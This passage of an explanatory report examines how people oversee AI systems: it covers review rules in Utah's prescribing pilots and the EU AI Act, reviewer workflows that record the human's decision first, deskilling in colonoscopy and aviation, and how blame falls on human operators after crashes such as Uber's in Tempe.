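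According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a pilot's AI ordinarily has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check it before the pilot moves to lighter monitoring. That rate is good evidence only if the clinicians decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. If they see it first and tend to accept it, agreement will be high even if the recommendations are bad. A sample of 250 renewals is also small for detecting rare harm. A system that makes a dangerous error in 1.2 per cent of renewals has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through all 250 without one, since (1 − 0.012)^250 ≈ 0.05.

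### What Article 14 requires

Europe's main rule, Article 14 of the EU AI Act, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (current text in European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system "in a safe state". Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*).

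| Part of the role | Utah draft | Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Change or reject before the output reaches the patient | Disregard, override, reverse or stop |
| Independent information | Enough to judge the output | Understand the system's limits and interpret its output |
| Time | Review does not count if there is too little | Not named, though "support" could include it |
| Competence | A licensed provider | Competence and training |
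| Protection | Nobody can make using the tool a condition of employment | Not named |

Utah's law protects a clinician who refuses to use the tool, but not one who uses it and annoys her manager by disagreeing with it. Neither law requires a reviewer to form her own view before she sees the tool's output.

Article 14 sets a looser standard for review than Utah does, because it only requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Someone who watches a screen with a stop button might satisfy Article 14 but would fail Utah's test. That flexibility is reasonable for a law that covers so many kinds of system, since no one can approve each action of a fast industrial controller. The Act is weaker on automation bias. The overseer must be able to "remain aware" of it, but physicians with 20 hours of AI literacy training still reasoned worse when a language model gave them bad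 suggestions.

The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose each of them wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4 per cent. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, both will confirm 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12 per cent. It therefore matters that the checks are separate, and an officer who can see that a colleague has already confirmed the match is not checking it separately. Requiring two confirmations also means that more true matches are rejected. If each officer wrongly rejects 5 per cent of true matches and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them will reject nearly 10 per cent.

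A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. The rule also does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, and those are the settings where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 as the start date for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

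### Mapping who can do what

Gaube and colleagues offer a way to describe oversight before anyone tries to improve it. They separate a task, such as finding bleeds on scans, from the oversight of that task, and divide oversight into at least three layers. At the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects one patient's report. At the systemic layer, developers watch for falling accuracy and retrain the software. At the compliance layer, an officer enforces the rules and contracts. People at each layer repeatedly monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. A radiologist who keeps seeing the same mistake cannot retrain the software, so she needs a way to reach the developers.

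They also distinguish three increasingly demanding standards for oversight. The first requires people to take over when the system fails, the second to detect its errors, and the third to work with it so well that the two together perform better than either alone. A hospital may buy software on the promise of the third standard but have staffed only for the first.

The framework comes with a template, which Gaube and colleagues tried on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Using it for the hiring example revealed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the job to the other, which could also happen in a two-person biometric check. The trials show that people can fill in the template and learn from it, but they didn't measure whether oversight then catches more errors.

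Chiodo and colleagues classify human review using the mathematical theory of oracle machines. An oracle machine is an idealised computer that can query an outside source, here a person, and continue with the answers. A question is a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different possible outputs, and the power to halt the machine doesn't count.

| Arrangement | Real queries | A route planner as an example |
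|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None: whatever f is, Tᶠ gives the same output or halts | It proposes one route, and the driver accepts or rejects it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end, and the answer is the output | It offers several routes, and the driver picks one |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no fixed limit | It and the driver work out the route together, question by question |

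Under this scheme, a clinician who can only accept or reject a prescription is a trivial monitor, and one who can rewrite it performs an endpoint action. Chiodo and colleagues want the law to promote involved interaction, because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing and lets the person supply facts and values. It is also more practical. In their example, the person answers 20 yes-or-no questions, and offering the same choice at the end would require a list of 2²⁰, or about a million, routes. They accept that a long exchange makes it harder to trace which answer led to the harm.

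The classification helps expose roles that are empty by design, but "trivial" is a misleading word for the power to stop a lethal prescription. The classification also covers only what a person could change, not whether she thinks before changing it. Answering twenty questions by reflex is no better than answering one, and Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that frequent interaction can hide superficial engagement. They therefore pair the scheme with a list of five places where failures start, all of which were involved in the Uber crash: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person and outside pressures.

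### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

The most direct way to get an independent judgement is to record it first:

1. The reviewer opens the case with the machine's answer hidden.
2. She enters her decision and how sure she is, and the system locks the entry.
3. The system shows her the machine's answer.
4. If the two differ, she keeps or changes hers and gives a reason.
5. A third person settles the disagreements that could do serious harm.

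The locked entries also show how accurate she is on her own and how often the machine's output leads her to change a right answer to a wrong one.

Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this order in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not take longer. The method therefore makes reviewers more independent, which helps only if their own judgement is sound. It also suits short cases better than long ones. It is impractical for a reviewer to write 3,000 lines of code to check an AI agent's version, but they can write down beforehand what the program must do.

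Other interfaces force reflection without requiring a full answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which predates today's chatbots, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos gave 199 people an AI's suggestions for cutting the carbohydrates in a meal. Some saw the suggestion straight away with an explanation. Others had to make their own choice before seeing it, wait for it, or click to ask for it. The designs that forced reflection reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, though people still followed many of them. The designs that reduced this reliance most were also the least popular.

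Kasneci and Kasneci recommend similar forcing steps for high-impact actions, and a text box where the reviewer justifies her decision in her own words. The box is worth having, but a reviewer in a hurry can now ask a language model to fill it in.

### Test cases, workload caps and audits

Airport security has a neat way of measuring catch rates during ordinary work. Software inserts the image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Once the screener has responded or missed it, the machine reveals that it was a test and records the result. This also stops threats from becoming so rare that screeners cease to expect them. The method, called threat image projection, can transfer to other kinds of review:

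1. Collect past cases in which the machine was wrong and the right answer is now certain.
2. Disguise them and mix them at random into the reviewer's queue.
3. Block the outputs so that a missed test can't harm anyone.
4. Tell her the result at once, and report catch rates over months.

Test cases resemble mistakes that somebody has already noticed, so a reviewer may do worse on new kinds of mistake. Regular tests may also make her more suspicious of everything and so raise her false override rate.

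The best precedent for workload caps is the American limit on how many cervical smears a screener can read. Congress tightened the law on laboratories in 1988, after reports that overworked screeners were missing cancers. Federal rules now let a screener read at most 100 slides in 24 hours and give her at least eight hours to read that many, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. Her supervisor sets a lower personal limit if her results warrant it. The rule shows that a regulator can set a workload cap, though it doesn't prove that 100 slides is the right one.

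The same rules make laboratories re-examine at least 10 per cent of the slides that screeners called normal. Few organisations that use AI similarly audit agreements as well as overrides. A manager who examines only overrides makes agreeing the safe choice and never learns about the errors that reviewers approved. Suppose a reviewer approves 950 outputs and overrides 50, and an auditor checks all the overrides and a sample of 50 approvals. The auditor finds that 20 of the overrides and 2 of the approvals were wrong. At that rate, the reviewer missed about 38 errors among the 950 approvals, nearly twice the number of correct outputs spoiled by overrides.

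### Stopping the system and routing cases

Toyota's assembly workers can pull a cord when they see a defect. A team leader comes to help, and if the two of them can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station, the line stops. Pulling the cord is a routine request for help, so workers don't have to be certain or especially brave to do it.

A similar rule for AI would let any reviewer pause the system without permission and require a supervisor to respond within a fixed time. The decision to restart it would belong to someone other than the person under pressure to meet the day's target. The organisation also has to plan for the pause, because a patient whose prescription renewal is held up still needs her tablets.

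An organisation can route doubtful cases to people by having the machine score its certainty in each case, using cases with known answers to choose a cut-off, and giving a person everything below it. This depends on how well the scores predict the machine's mistakes, which varied a good deal between the models that Chatrath and colleagues tested. Fixed rules can catch some of the mistakes that the machine scores as certain. In Utah's prescribing pilots, the system must hand over to a person if there are signs that a condition is worsening or if the patient's identity doesn't match, and a patient can ask for a person without giving a reason. The Utah office also says it writes the agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less.

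### Redesigning an approver's job

Suppose a clinician approves 400 AI-recommended prescription renewals a day and has one minute for each. Eight of them should not go ahead. These figures are invented, but a clinic could measure each of them.

The manager first plants five test cases a day for 20 days, and the clinician catches 15 of the 100. A second clinician's audit shows that the first also wrongly refuses 0.5 per cent of the correct renewals.

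One minute is plainly too short to review a prescription renewal. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) lists what the reviewer may have to judge: whether the patient's condition has changed, whether laboratory tests are overdue, whether side effects have appeared and whether a newly added medicine interacts with the old one. At 90 seconds for each, a review takes six minutes.

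The manager therefore caps her day at 60 cases, which take 360 minutes, and leaves the other 40 minutes for difficult cases and feedback. Her queue contains the 45 renewals that the machine or the fixed rules mark as doubtful, 10 chosen at random from the rest, and 5 tests. She reads the patient's record and enters her decision before she sees the recommendation. She can refuse or change a renewal, and can suspend a drug group if she finds two similar errors in a day. She has no target for how often she agrees with the recommendations.

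After another 20 days she has caught 75 of 100 test cases, and her false override rate has risen to 2 per cent because she now looks harder. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, since the 95 per cent intervals for her catch rate run from about 9 to 23 per cent before the change and from 66 to 82 per cent after it. A single day's results are much weaker evidence. Even with a true catch rate of 75 per cent, she would miss two or more of the five test cases on over a third of days, so her manager shouldn't reprimand her for one bad day.

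If five of the eight real errors are among the 45 doubtful cases, the daily results are as follows. The last column counts a wrong renewal as ten times as harmful as a wrong refusal.

| Arrangement | Reviewers | Wrong renewals that go through | Correct renewals refused | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 8.0 | 0 | 80 |
| 400 approvals at one minute | 1 | 6.8 | 2.0 | 70 |
| Doubtful cases and a random sample at six minutes | 1 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 43 |
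| Every case at six minutes | 8 | 2.0 | 7.8 | 28 |

The redesigned job does much more good for the same salary, but 345 renewals a day now go out without anyone looking at them. Under Utah's draft, these renewals would not count as meaningfully reviewed, so the clinic would need an agreement with the state. Reviewing every case properly would take eight clinicians. Whether the review is worth seven more salaries depends on how much a wrong renewal would harm a patient, which differs between a skin cream and a blood thinner.

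She can use the random sample to check whether the routing works, but this takes time. If she catches 75 per cent of errors and finds none in 200 sampled cases over 20 days, the true error rate among the unmarked renewals could still be as high as 2 per cent, or about seven errors a day. If she found none for a year, the upper limit would be well under one a day.

The catch rate matters more than any other figure here. If she caught only 30 per cent of the test cases at six minutes each, the harm score would be about 66, hardly better than before. Before hiring seven more people to do the same job, the manager should then find out whether she lacks information, skill or the confidence to refuse.

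## How do people keep skills that machines now exercise?

The clinician in the redesigned renewals job stays in practice, because she makes 60 decisions a day before she sees the machine's. A grid controller may go for months without running the network by hand and then have to do it in an emergency. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of use after a machine takes over the task. It threatens any role whose holder has to check a machine or take over from it, because people can keep such a job long after they have lost the ability to do it.

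### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, set out the problem in a few pages, mainly about chemical plants and similar industries. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Taking over a failing plant requires more skill than running a healthy one.
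2. People keep those skills only by using them.
3. The better the automation works, the less often operators use them.
4. So the better the automation works, the less prepared operators are when it fails.

Suppose a controller used to deal with one fault a week, and software now handles 49 of every 50. She now deals with about one a year, the one the software couldn't solve.

Bainbridge described several things that operators lose when they only monitor an automated process. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. After years of watching a screen, the expert may overshoot too, and then she can't easily tell whether the fault or her own corrections are making the readings swing. She also forgets how the plant behaves, as people forget school subjects they once passed exams in. And she doesn't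 know what the plant has been doing in the last hour. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

Her remedies depended on how the plant could fail. If shutting it down is cheap and simple, the machine should do it automatically, and nobody needs to stay practised at rescuing it. If a failure takes only seconds, a person can't help, so nobody should build the plant without a reliable automatic response. A practised human is needed only when shutdown isn't cheap and simple but there is time to act, as with an aircraft in flight. For those cases she suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or a simulator if that was impractical.

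The paper is mostly argument, with little data of its own. In *Ironies of Automation* (2017), a tribute to the paper, the retired American accident investigator Strauch counted about 1,800 works that cited the original and judged the problems it described still unresolved. The citations show the paper's influence, but the second step of its argument needs testing, because some skills may last much longer than others.

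### Slow to take over

In an experiment published in 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions using stored rules. Some people had more control over the decisions than others. When the system failed, people who had been relying on it took longer to decide for themselves, and these delays were associated with a poorer understanding of the situation. People who had kept more control lost less of that understanding.

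A laboratory session is too short for a skill to fade, so the delay must have had another cause. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from working things out to passively watching. A controller could therefore pass every skills test and still take over badly.

Drivers have a similar problem. Schwarz cites data suggesting that when a highly automated car hands over control, its driver may need about 15 seconds to take charge and as many as 40 to steady the car fully. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 460 metres in 15 seconds and 1.2 kilometres in 40.

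One possible solution is to automate less, so that the person always does part of the task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored partial automation in a control task. But *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that few studies had tested the idea systematically and that their results were "somewhat mixed". Sharing the task seems sensible where it has few drawbacks, but it hasn't been proven to work.

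### Two studies of colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected polyps on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Two recent studies examined endoscopists' unaided detection after they had worked with the software.

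Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked back at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. In colonoscopies done without AI, the detection rate was six percentage points lower in the three months after the centres introduced AI than in the three months before.

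*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. It found no significant lasting gain or loss of skill. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means the endoscopists were less likely to find something after exposure to AI than before.

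| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, each with over 2,000 past procedures | 6 with over 1,000 and 7 with 100 to 1,000 |
| Colonoscopies | 1,443 without AI | 5,013, of which 1,739 with AI |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| When the final measurement took place | While AI was in use on other days | After AI had gone |
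| Unaided rate before | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%, inexperienced 31.9% |
| Unaided rate after | 22.4% | Experienced 27.2%, inexperienced 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), inexperienced 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The results conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian interval for experienced endoscopists is consistent with a true fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish fall. An odds ratio between 0.76 and 0.89 would fit both studies, although they measured different things.

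Pedersen and colleagues think timing explains much of the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any bad habits were fresh, and the effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to emergencies, because software usually fails while people are still used to having it. The Polish result may also reflect less effort rather than less skill, since someone who has had AI help all week may search less carefully on a day without it.

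What the studies counted could also matter. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. If the doctors were mainly missing very small growths, the Norwegian measure might not have shown it, because it ignored polyps under 5 mm.

The Polish fall may also have had little to do with AI. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the study has no record of how long they spent looking. In an independent commentary, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) points to the missing times and to differences between the patients that statistical adjustment probably didn't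 remove.

Another figure from Poland supports this doubt. After the software arrived, the detection rate in examinations that used it was 25.3 per cent, no better than the 28.4 per cent doctors had managed before. Since AI usually raises detection in trials, a change in patients or workload may have lowered both rates. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials may exaggerate AI's benefit, because they compare it with doctors whose skills have already declined through exposure to AI. Nobody can tell from these data which explanation is right, because neither study followed endoscopists who never used AI. The Polish period also lasted only three months, and neither study can show whether more patients went on to develop cancer.

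By contrast, a longer Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found that endoscopists' unaided detection did not decline over three years after AI was introduced, according to a summary by Pedersen and colleagues. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, presents this as reassuring, though endoscopists may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. Sánchez classes deskilling as a signal, meaning a finding that rests on a single study or a weak design, which fairly describes the evidence in colonoscopy. Hospitals therefore have enough reason to measure their doctors' unaided performance, but too little evidence to assume that it is falling.

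### How pilots practise what they rarely do

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting, which left two co-pilots to fly by hand at 35,000 feet. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, which means the wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

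French investigators reported in 2012 that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. The accident closely fits Bainbridge's account of an unusual fault, a sudden handover and too little time to work out what was happening. But other crews had lost their airspeed readings in much the same way and kept control. The stall warning also misled the pilots, because it cut out when the measured speed became very low and came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. Either more practice or a better warning might have saved the flight.

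Airlines already had two ways of maintaining pilots' skills. Pilots regularly train and are tested in a simulator, where they rehearse emergencies such as an engine failure on take-off. They must also requalify if they haven't made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Neither requirement gave them much practice at flying by hand at 35,000 feet, where the autopilot normally flies the plane.

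In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add the missing practice. Since March 2019, pilots have had to train in simulators for full stalls, recovering from extreme pitch or bank angles, and flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings. The FAA acted largely because of another stall, which killed 50 people near Buffalo, New York, four months before the Air France crash.

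The FAA has been less strict about practice on ordinary flights. Since January 2013 it has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable, but it sets no minimum number of hours. The US transport department's inspector general concluded in 2016 that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often pilots flew by hand. An airline can therefore endorse manual flying in its handbook even if its pilots rarely do it.

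The FAA estimated that the 2013 training rule as a whole would cost the industry between $274 million and $354 million and bring benefits of about $689 million. The benefit estimate is less certain because it depends on how many crashes the training prevents, and fatal airline crashes are too rare to measure that well. Flying by hand with passengers on board takes up more of the crew's attention, which two pilots can spare more easily than one, and it is a bad idea in a storm or on a crowded approach.

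The evidence is better on which skills fade. In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator without the automation. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but largely intact, even among those who seldom practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a moving map or recognising that an instrument had failed. This qualifies Bainbridge's second step, because physical control seems to last longer than she feared. The results also suggest that an hour of steering practice may be less useful than an hour of working out where the aircraft is and what to do next.

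Simulator training can also be too predictable, and pilots who rehearse the same few emergencies every year may become good at handling only those. In an earlier study by Casner and colleagues, 18 airline pilots handled stalls and other emergencies well when they arose as they did in training, but much less consistently when they came as a surprise. Bainbridge had already recognised that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. She wanted training to teach general strategies, and thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extend the point to training, procedures and design, each of which can worsen the problem it is meant to solve.

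A hospital could copy this regular manual practice, but doing so might harm patients. Sánchez reports that in the Swedish breast-screening trial, software cut the reading workload by 44 per cent and raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. If the hospital read one scan in ten without the software, its workload would still fall by about 40 per cent, but it would expect to find 1.4 fewer cancers for every 1,000 women in the practice group. The radiologist could instead record her own reading before she sees the software's, which would give her practice without withholding the software from any patient. This takes more of her time, but that seems better than missing cancers.

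### Where the next senior reviewer comes from

Everyone in the Polish study had learned to find polyps before the software existed. Similarly, Bainbridge observed in 1983 that the people monitoring automated plants were mostly former manual operators. The automated systems were "riding on their skills", she wrote, and later generations could not be expected to have them. Refresher practice is not enough for juniors who never learned the skill.

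The Norwegian study is some of the best evidence on learners, although it is thin. The seven less experienced endoscopists raised their detection rate from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, and their rate was 36.3 per cent after they stopped using it. The apparent lasting gain disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between endoscopists. Two of the stronger detectors did just over half of the examinations in the last phase, while three of the seven did 25 or fewer each.

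That is slightly worrying, because trainees should have improved with or without AI between the first and last phases, which were about 17 months apart on average. Perhaps they had already learned most of what they were going to learn, or perhaps the software detected some things they would have learned from by noticing them themselves. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no trainees who worked without AI throughout.

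It is also unclear whether AI helps trainees most. Pedersen and colleagues recommend prioritising trainees for AI assistance because it had no measurable benefit for the experienced group. But in a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, AI raised experts' detection rate from 47.3 to 59.9 per cent and made no significant difference to non-experts. In Okumura's study, endoscopists who already found many adenomas learned faster after AI was introduced, while those who found fewer did not.

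Experiments outside medicine suggest that how learners use AI matters more than whether they use it. In a study published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested AI help with mathematics on nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice sessions than those without one, but 17 per cent worse in the exam, which they took without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, working with the AI company Anthropic, reported a trial in which 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 per cent in a quiz afterwards, and those without one scored 67 per cent. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write the code. Both studies tested people soon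 after they had learned the material, so they provide little evidence about who becomes an expert ten years later.

Juniors also need to get hired. In a 2025 paper, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to show that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 per cent in the jobs most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger found in the same year that American firms that adopted generative AI later employed fewer juniors than other firms, mainly because they hired fewer.

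Other economists doubt that AI is the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before the decline, and technology companies were cutting back after a hiring spree during the pandemic. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish surveys of AI use to official employment records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. But the American evidence is harder to dismiss than this suggests, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the gap after allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm, and an average across all Danish workers could hide a problem among new entrants. Programmers and customer service staff heavily influence the American figures, though, so they don't show that hospitals or power companies are running out of trainees.

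A shortage of senior staff would take years to appear. Suppose a department needs ten senior reviewers, each of whom trains for eight years and then works for 25. On average, it loses one every two and a half years. If half of its trainees leave the field when they finish training, it must take on 0.8 trainees a year, and so have six or seven in training at any time. If it stops hiring trainees for five years, it will save money and nobody will notice a shortage at first. But starting eight years after the freeze began, the department will gain no new seniors for five years, and two of the ten will retire in that time. Training another replacement will then take eight years, however much the department spends, unless it can hire a senior reviewer from elsewhere.

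An employer may not train its own staff if it can hire people trained elsewhere. A hospital that lets juniors do slow, unassisted work bears the cost, and a rival can recruit them when they qualify. Professional bodies and regulators can reduce this problem by making every employer train. For example, they can require juniors to complete a number of unassisted cases and then take a test without the machine before they qualify.

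Machines could improve some of this training. A junior radiologist used to learn from whatever patients came in, and might wait years to see a rare cancer. Software can now show her a thousand old scans with known outcomes, chosen to include the kinds of cases she gets wrong, and give her the answer immediately. That could replace much of the routine work, though she can't learn from old scans how to question a worried patient or when to overrule a colleague.

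Sometimes the right decision is to let the skill go. Few people would pay to keep lift operators in practice. Before paying to maintain a skill, an employer should establish that the role is still load-bearing and will probably remain so when today's trainees are senior, which is hard to forecast over eight years of rapid progress in AI. Where a missed error could kill someone, wasting a few salaries on training that turns out to be unnecessary is a much less serious mistake than training nobody and ending up with reviewers who can't tell when the machine is wrong.

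## Who answers when person and machine err together?

When a machine makes a mistake and the person watching it fails to step in, the person often takes most of the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at the Data & Society Research Institute, named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator can similarly absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technology. A moral crumple zone is a person blamed for a system they had little control over. It is almost the reverse of a responsibility gap, where nobody had enough control to answer for the harm.

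One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, newspapers were blaming human error. Yet the control room had no direct gauge of the water level, and the tank operators had to infer it from stayed full throughout. Managers had also put up with a clogged pipe for weeks before it set off the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but objects to treating those mistakes as the whole explanation. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a faulty system can stay in use once the operator has taken the blame for it.

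### The Tempe crash

Elish began her paper with the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. At the time nobody knew whether the car's safety driver would face charges.

The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console and kept looking down at it. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded from video and vehicle data that she looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB also found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the collision.

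Uber had made the driver's attention the last safeguard against a crash. Its software tracked Herzberg while the car covered more than 100 metres, but never classified her as a pedestrian. The company had switched off the collision warning and automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car, and had designed its own system to leave emergency braking to the driver. It had also cut the crew from two people to one, and did little to check that the remaining driver was watching the road. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, most of them minor. Arizona's authorities had collected no safety information from the companies testing there.

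The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The agency doesn't assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of civil trials for damages. Its chairman nevertheless called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by a company that had not put safety first (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*, 2019).

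In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor said she saw no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*.

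| Party | What it could have changed | What it faced |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Whether she watched the road and braked | A criminal conviction and three years' probation |
| Uber | Emergency braking, warnings, crew size, checks on drivers' attention | A reported settlement with the family and no criminal charge |
| Arizona | Whether companies could test there, and on what conditions | Criticism from the NTSB |

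Vasquez doesn't fit Elish's definition perfectly, because she could probably have prevented the death by doing her job. But the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of relying on automation, and a company with about 40 test cars should have expected some driver to look away at the wrong moment. Automatic braking would have protected people from every car whose driver was not looking, while a more careful driver would have protected them from only one. Uber made Volvo's braking system available again only after the fatal crash, though it did not need a conviction to do so.

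### Radiologists before mock juries

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues tested whether AI makes jurors harsher towards doctors. In the first of two experiments, published in NEJM AI in 2025, 652 adults each read one of five versions of a malpractice case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed. The versions differed in whether an AI system had also examined the scan, whether it had flagged the bleed, and whether the reader learned how often it was wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the design, and Nonalgorithmic gives more precise figures.

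In the second experiment, published in Nature Health in 2026, the AI always flagged the bleed and the radiologist always disagreed. Some of the 282 participants (AJMC, 2026) read that the radiologist had looked at the scan only after seeing the flag, while others read that the radiologist had also looked at it beforehand.

| What participants read | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| First experiment: no AI | 56.3% |
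| AI also missed the bleed | About 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI flagged it, and participants learned that half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |
| Second experiment: radiologist read the scan once, after the flag | 74.7% (106 of 142) |
| Radiologist read it before and after the flag | 52.9% (74 of 140) |

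In the first experiment, the flag increased the share of people who sided against the radiologist by about 17 percentage points. With roughly 130 people in each group, the true increase could plausibly be from 5 to 28 points. The six-point difference between missing a bleed alone and missing it along with the AI is small enough to be due to chance.

The jurors' reaction was partly reasonable, because a radiologist who misses a bleed after a warning had more to go on than one who got no warning. But how much a warning helps depends on its quality, and people who weren't told the error rate seem to have assumed that the software was very good. Bernstein thinks people often treat AI as magic that gets everything right.

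The participants each judged a short written case on their own, while real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate together. Most malpractice suits against radiologists also never reach trial, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* But lawyers settle cases partly based on what they expect a jury would do, so jurors' attitudes can still affect what a doctor's insurer pays.

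### Why it is safer to agree

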